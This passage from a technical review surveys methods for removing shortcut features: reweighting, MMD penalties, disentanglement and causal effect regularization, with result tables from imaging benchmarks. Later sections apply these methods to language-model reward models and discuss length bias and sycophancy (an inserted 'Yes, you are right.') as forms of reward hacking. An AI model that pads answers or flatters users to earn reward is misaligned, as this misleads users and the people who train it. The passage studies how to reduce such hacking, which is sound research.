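Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, keep the overall penalty but remove the conflict with the core feature. They assume that the label and the attribute both produce the image, and that neither causes the other. Each example gets the weight

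u(y, v) = P(y)·P(v) / P(y, v)

which they apply to both the prediction loss and the MMD of the representation. If the label and the attribute are balanced and agree in 90% of examples, the weight is 0.25/0.45 = 0.56 when they agree and 0.25/0.05 = 5 when they don't. The attribute no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so a model that uses only the core feature has zero penalty.

Without the weights, the conflict is severe. A perfect classifier would answer "positive" for 90% of the examples with the attribute and 10% of those without it. A classifier that made these shares equal could be at most 60% accurate.

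Weights alone should be enough with unlimited data. In a finite sample, each rare example counts nine times as much as a common one, which makes the results more variable. The within-label penalty needs no weights but splits each batch into small groups. If 10% of examples are positive, a batch of 16 has only one or two positives to divide between the attribute's values.

In one experiment, the task was to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the attribute. Most women in the training data had pneumonia and most men did not, so sex matched the diagnosis for 90% of patients. The table gives the AUC on test data with the same pattern and on test data where sex was unrelated to the diagnosis.

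| Training | Same pattern | Sex uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with weight decay | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Overall MMD, no weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Within-label MMD | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Overall MMD with weights | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The combination did best under the shift. But the first row is surprisingly low, since a network that can use the patient's sex should do well when the pattern is unchanged. The AUC had a standard error of about 0.06 over five runs, so ordinary training may have been unstable.

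Attribute labels also help users choose λ. Users need the labels to weight the validation data so that it resembles data without the spurious correlation. Makar and colleagues first discard any model whose MMD on validation data is significantly above zero, then choose the most accurate of the rest.

Like other weighting schemes, this one cannot handle the skin-lesion archive, because the archive has no malignant lesions with patches. A within-label penalty could still compare benign lesions with and without patches, but it could not do the same for malignant ones.

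### Separating the attribute from the task

Some methods split the representation into two parts, one for the label and one for the attribute, and penalise dependence between them. Müller and Berens (2026) compared several measures of this dependence in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. Distance correlation compares the distances between examples in one part with those in the other. Mutual information is another general measure, estimated by an extra network. They also tried an adversarial penalty and rebalancing, which samples rare combinations of label and attribute more often.

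Label and attribute agreed in 95% of the training images, and the test data reversed this relationship. The chest X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the attribute was again sex. The retinal scan task was to detect deposits called drusen, and the attribute was an artificial noise filter. The fourth column shows how accurately a simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from the part of the representation meant for the diagnosis, where 50% is ideal.

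| Method | X-rays, AUC | Retinal scans, AUC | Sex recovered | Training time on X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 min |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 min |
| Adversary | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 min |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 min |

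On the X-rays, rebalancing alone achieved almost all of the improvement in AUC, although it left more information about sex in the representation. Distance correlation barely helped without rebalancing. This fits the argument about overall independence, because two parts that predict strongly correlated labels cannot be independent of each other. But mutual information did well without rebalancing, which the argument does not explain.

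The benchmark also includes an MMD penalty, which did poorly. Unlike the penalties above, it compares the distribution of one part of the representation with that of the other. Two identical parts would have an MMD of zero even though they are completely dependent. The result is therefore weak evidence about MMD penalties that compare examples with and without an attribute.

The benefit of the corrections depended on how strongly the attribute was correlated with the label. On handwritten digits, where the attribute was line thickness, the corrections made little difference until label and attribute agreed in more than 85% of the training images.

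### Penalties based on group averages

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, compute the average representation for each combination of label and attribute. Differences between attributes within a label give a spurious direction Δ_spur, and differences between labels within an attribute give a core direction Δ_core. With β for the weights of the final layer, the penalty is

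λ_spur · cor(β, Δ_spur) · ‖Δ_spur‖ − λ_core · cor(β, Δ_core) · ‖Δ_core‖

where cor measures how closely the weights align with a direction. The first term discourages use of the spurious direction and the second rewards use of the core one. They add this to a loss that gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest error, a method called GroupDRO.

The table gives accuracy on the worst group. For the coloured digits, either colour matched the label in the stated share of examples, or one group was missing from the training data.

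| Test | Unpenalised | GroupDRO | GroupDRO + penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, 95% | 10.1% | 70.7% | 72.8% |
| Coloured digits, 99% | 8.5% | 38.7% | 56.0% |
| Coloured digits, one group missing | 9.7% | 44.1% | 59.6% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 78.6% | 91.2% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.8% | 76.0% | 76.8% |

GroupDRO accounts for most of the improvement at 95%, and the penalty matters more when a group is tiny or missing. It is less clear that the penalty works for the stated reason, because Park and colleagues' formula takes the absolute value of each coordinate of a difference. This turns (1, −1) into (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the real difference. The formula also averages alignment over the classes, so a positive alignment for one class can cancel a negative one for another.

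### Estimating how spurious an attribute is

The methods so far require a firm decision that an attribute is spurious. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, estimate this from the data instead. For each attribute, they first estimate its causal effect T on the label, meaning how much the probability of the label would change if someone changed the attribute. They then penalise

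(f(x) − f(x′) − T)²

where x′ is a copy of x with a different value of the attribute. If T is zero, the penalty asks for complete invariance. If T is 0.4, it asks for the output to change by 0.4.

The estimates can be badly wrong when the correlation is strong. In one test of predicting the sentiment of tweets, the attribute was the author's race, which should have no effect. The estimates were 0.01 and 0.02 when race and sentiment were uncorrelated, but 0.31 and 0.37 when they matched in 99% of examples. Even so, when GPT-3 rewrote the tweets to change the race-specific content, the penalised classifier's predictions changed less than those of any other method. Its accuracy was similar to that of ordinary training.

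Kumar and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear setting, the estimates need only rank core features far enough above spurious ones. The method has no guarantee when the label causes the input, as in the skin photographs. Editing a lesion's border in a photograph doesn't change whether the patient has cancer, so the border, like the patch, has zero causal effect on the diagnosis. With correct estimates, the penalty would therefore suppress both.

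### Length in reward models

These penalties now have an important use in training language models. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model r learns to predict their choices by minimising

−log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The language model then trains to produce answers with high rewards. If the reward model favours long answers, this training makes the answers longer whether or not they improve. Length, formatting and agreement with the user can all act as style features here.

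Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, give the reward model two outputs, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). Their sum has to predict people's choices. An extra term in the loss is

|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

where ρ is the correlation across a batch. This pushes information about length out of r_Q and into r_L. Another term keeps the weights of the two outputs at right angles. The language model then trains on r_Q alone.

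People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The table's last column follows from that share and the two accuracies.

| Reward model | Rank correlation with length | Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | Accuracy when they chose the shorter | Share of pairs where the model favours the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.42 | 86.8% | 39.3% | 78% |
| ODIN | 0.01 | 82.4% | 45.4% | 73% |

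The correlation between reward and length almost disappeared, but ODIN still favoured the longer answer more often than people did. This may be because the correlation is measured across answers to different prompts, while the loss for predicting choices compares only answers to the same prompt. The reward model can therefore lower the correlation by giving lower rewards to every answer on prompts that tend to get long answers, without removing the incentive to write a longer answer to a given prompt. Measuring the correlation among answers to the same prompt would test this.

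GPT-4 and eight students judged the language models trained with ODIN to be better than models trained with the ordinary reward when comparing responses of similar length. A simpler remedy, subtracting a fixed amount of reward per token, helped less.

### Agreement and other attributes

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply an MMD penalty to the reward model. For length, they sort answers into bins and add up the MMD over all pairs of bins. One version computes the MMD over all answers, and the other computes it separately for chosen and rejected answers.

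To test agreement with the user, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. They then sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the overall penalty and 19.8% with the within-label penalty. The theory of Veitch and colleagues would suggest this order, because the researchers added the phrase according to which answer was chosen, so the label caused the text.

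The improvement may be smaller than it looks. If every answer had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, a share of 19.8% would mean that about 97% of individual answers still contained it, compared with 99.8% for the ordinary reward model. The user's suggested answer was also always correct in these prompts, so the experiment tests reliance on a stock phrase and doesn't show whether the model would endorse false claims.

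The same penalties reduced other biases, but sometimes lowered accuracy. In film reviews where mentions of music, acting or comedy were linked to positive sentiment, the within-label version reduced the bias for music from 13.5 to 2.9 on a scale where zero is ideal, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned music fell from 74% to 56%. The overall version left more bias (9.5) but raised that accuracy to 88%. On restaurant reviews, the ordinary model's accuracy was between 59% and 79%, and either version raised it to at least 94%. The ordinary model's accuracy is low for such an easy task, so unstable training may explain part of this gain.

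For race, gender and age, the average discrimination score fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the within-label version and to 0.058 with the overall version. Neither version was always better. The causal structure of real preference data is also harder to identify than that of an artificial phrase.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's representation into a causal and a non-causal part, and predicts preferences from the causal part. It uses an adversarial penalty to remove information about the reward from the non-causal part, whereas such penalties usually remove information about the attribute from the part used for prediction.

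*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) applies the idea to the language model's own answers. If two prompts differ only in the user's demographic details, the answers should have the same distribution of conclusions, recommendations and tone. The paper argues that neither standard reward models nor GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, enforces this, and introduces training objectives that do. It uses the reward as a practical proxy for these properties. But equal rewards don't guarantee equal treatment, because two quite different recommendations can receive the same reward.

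Other methods change the text instead of adding a dependence penalty. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on additional, altered data. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) makes the same causal assumptions as Makar and colleagues but does not change training. Instead, a language model rewrites the input at test time with a different value of the attribute, for example by changing the names and pronouns in a biography.

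### When length or format is part of quality

An answer is sometimes better because it is longer. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A model that is invariant to enthusiasm must ignore the extra detail, even if it is useful everywhere. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best counterfactually invariant model therefore does not always perform best in the worst case, and they leave it to the user to judge whether a dependence is spurious.

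Reward models have the same problem. Repeating the question makes an answer longer without improving it, while adding a missing step to a proof makes it longer and better. A penalty on dependence between reward and length doesn't distinguish between these changes. Wang and colleagues note how hard it is to turn an answer of length 100 into a counterfactual answer of length 50. Part of the difficulty is deciding what should stay the same. If the content must stay the same, only padding can change, so the attribute the user wants to penalise is padding rather than length.

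The right format depends on the prompt. A table may help someone compare three phones but would be out of place in a letter of condolence. Making the reward independent of tables overall would not teach the model this difference. Agreement should likewise depend on whether the user is right, so a reward that ignored agreement would not favour correct confirmations over mistaken objections. A better test of flattery would compare agreement with true claims to agreement with false ones.

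As a compromise, Kumar and colleagues' penalty could be used to make the reward change with length by an estimated amount instead of not at all. But the estimate would come from human preferences, so it would include any bias people have towards long answers. Comparing answers with the same content but different amounts of padding would separate this bias from the legitimate effect of length, provided someone can check that the content is the same.
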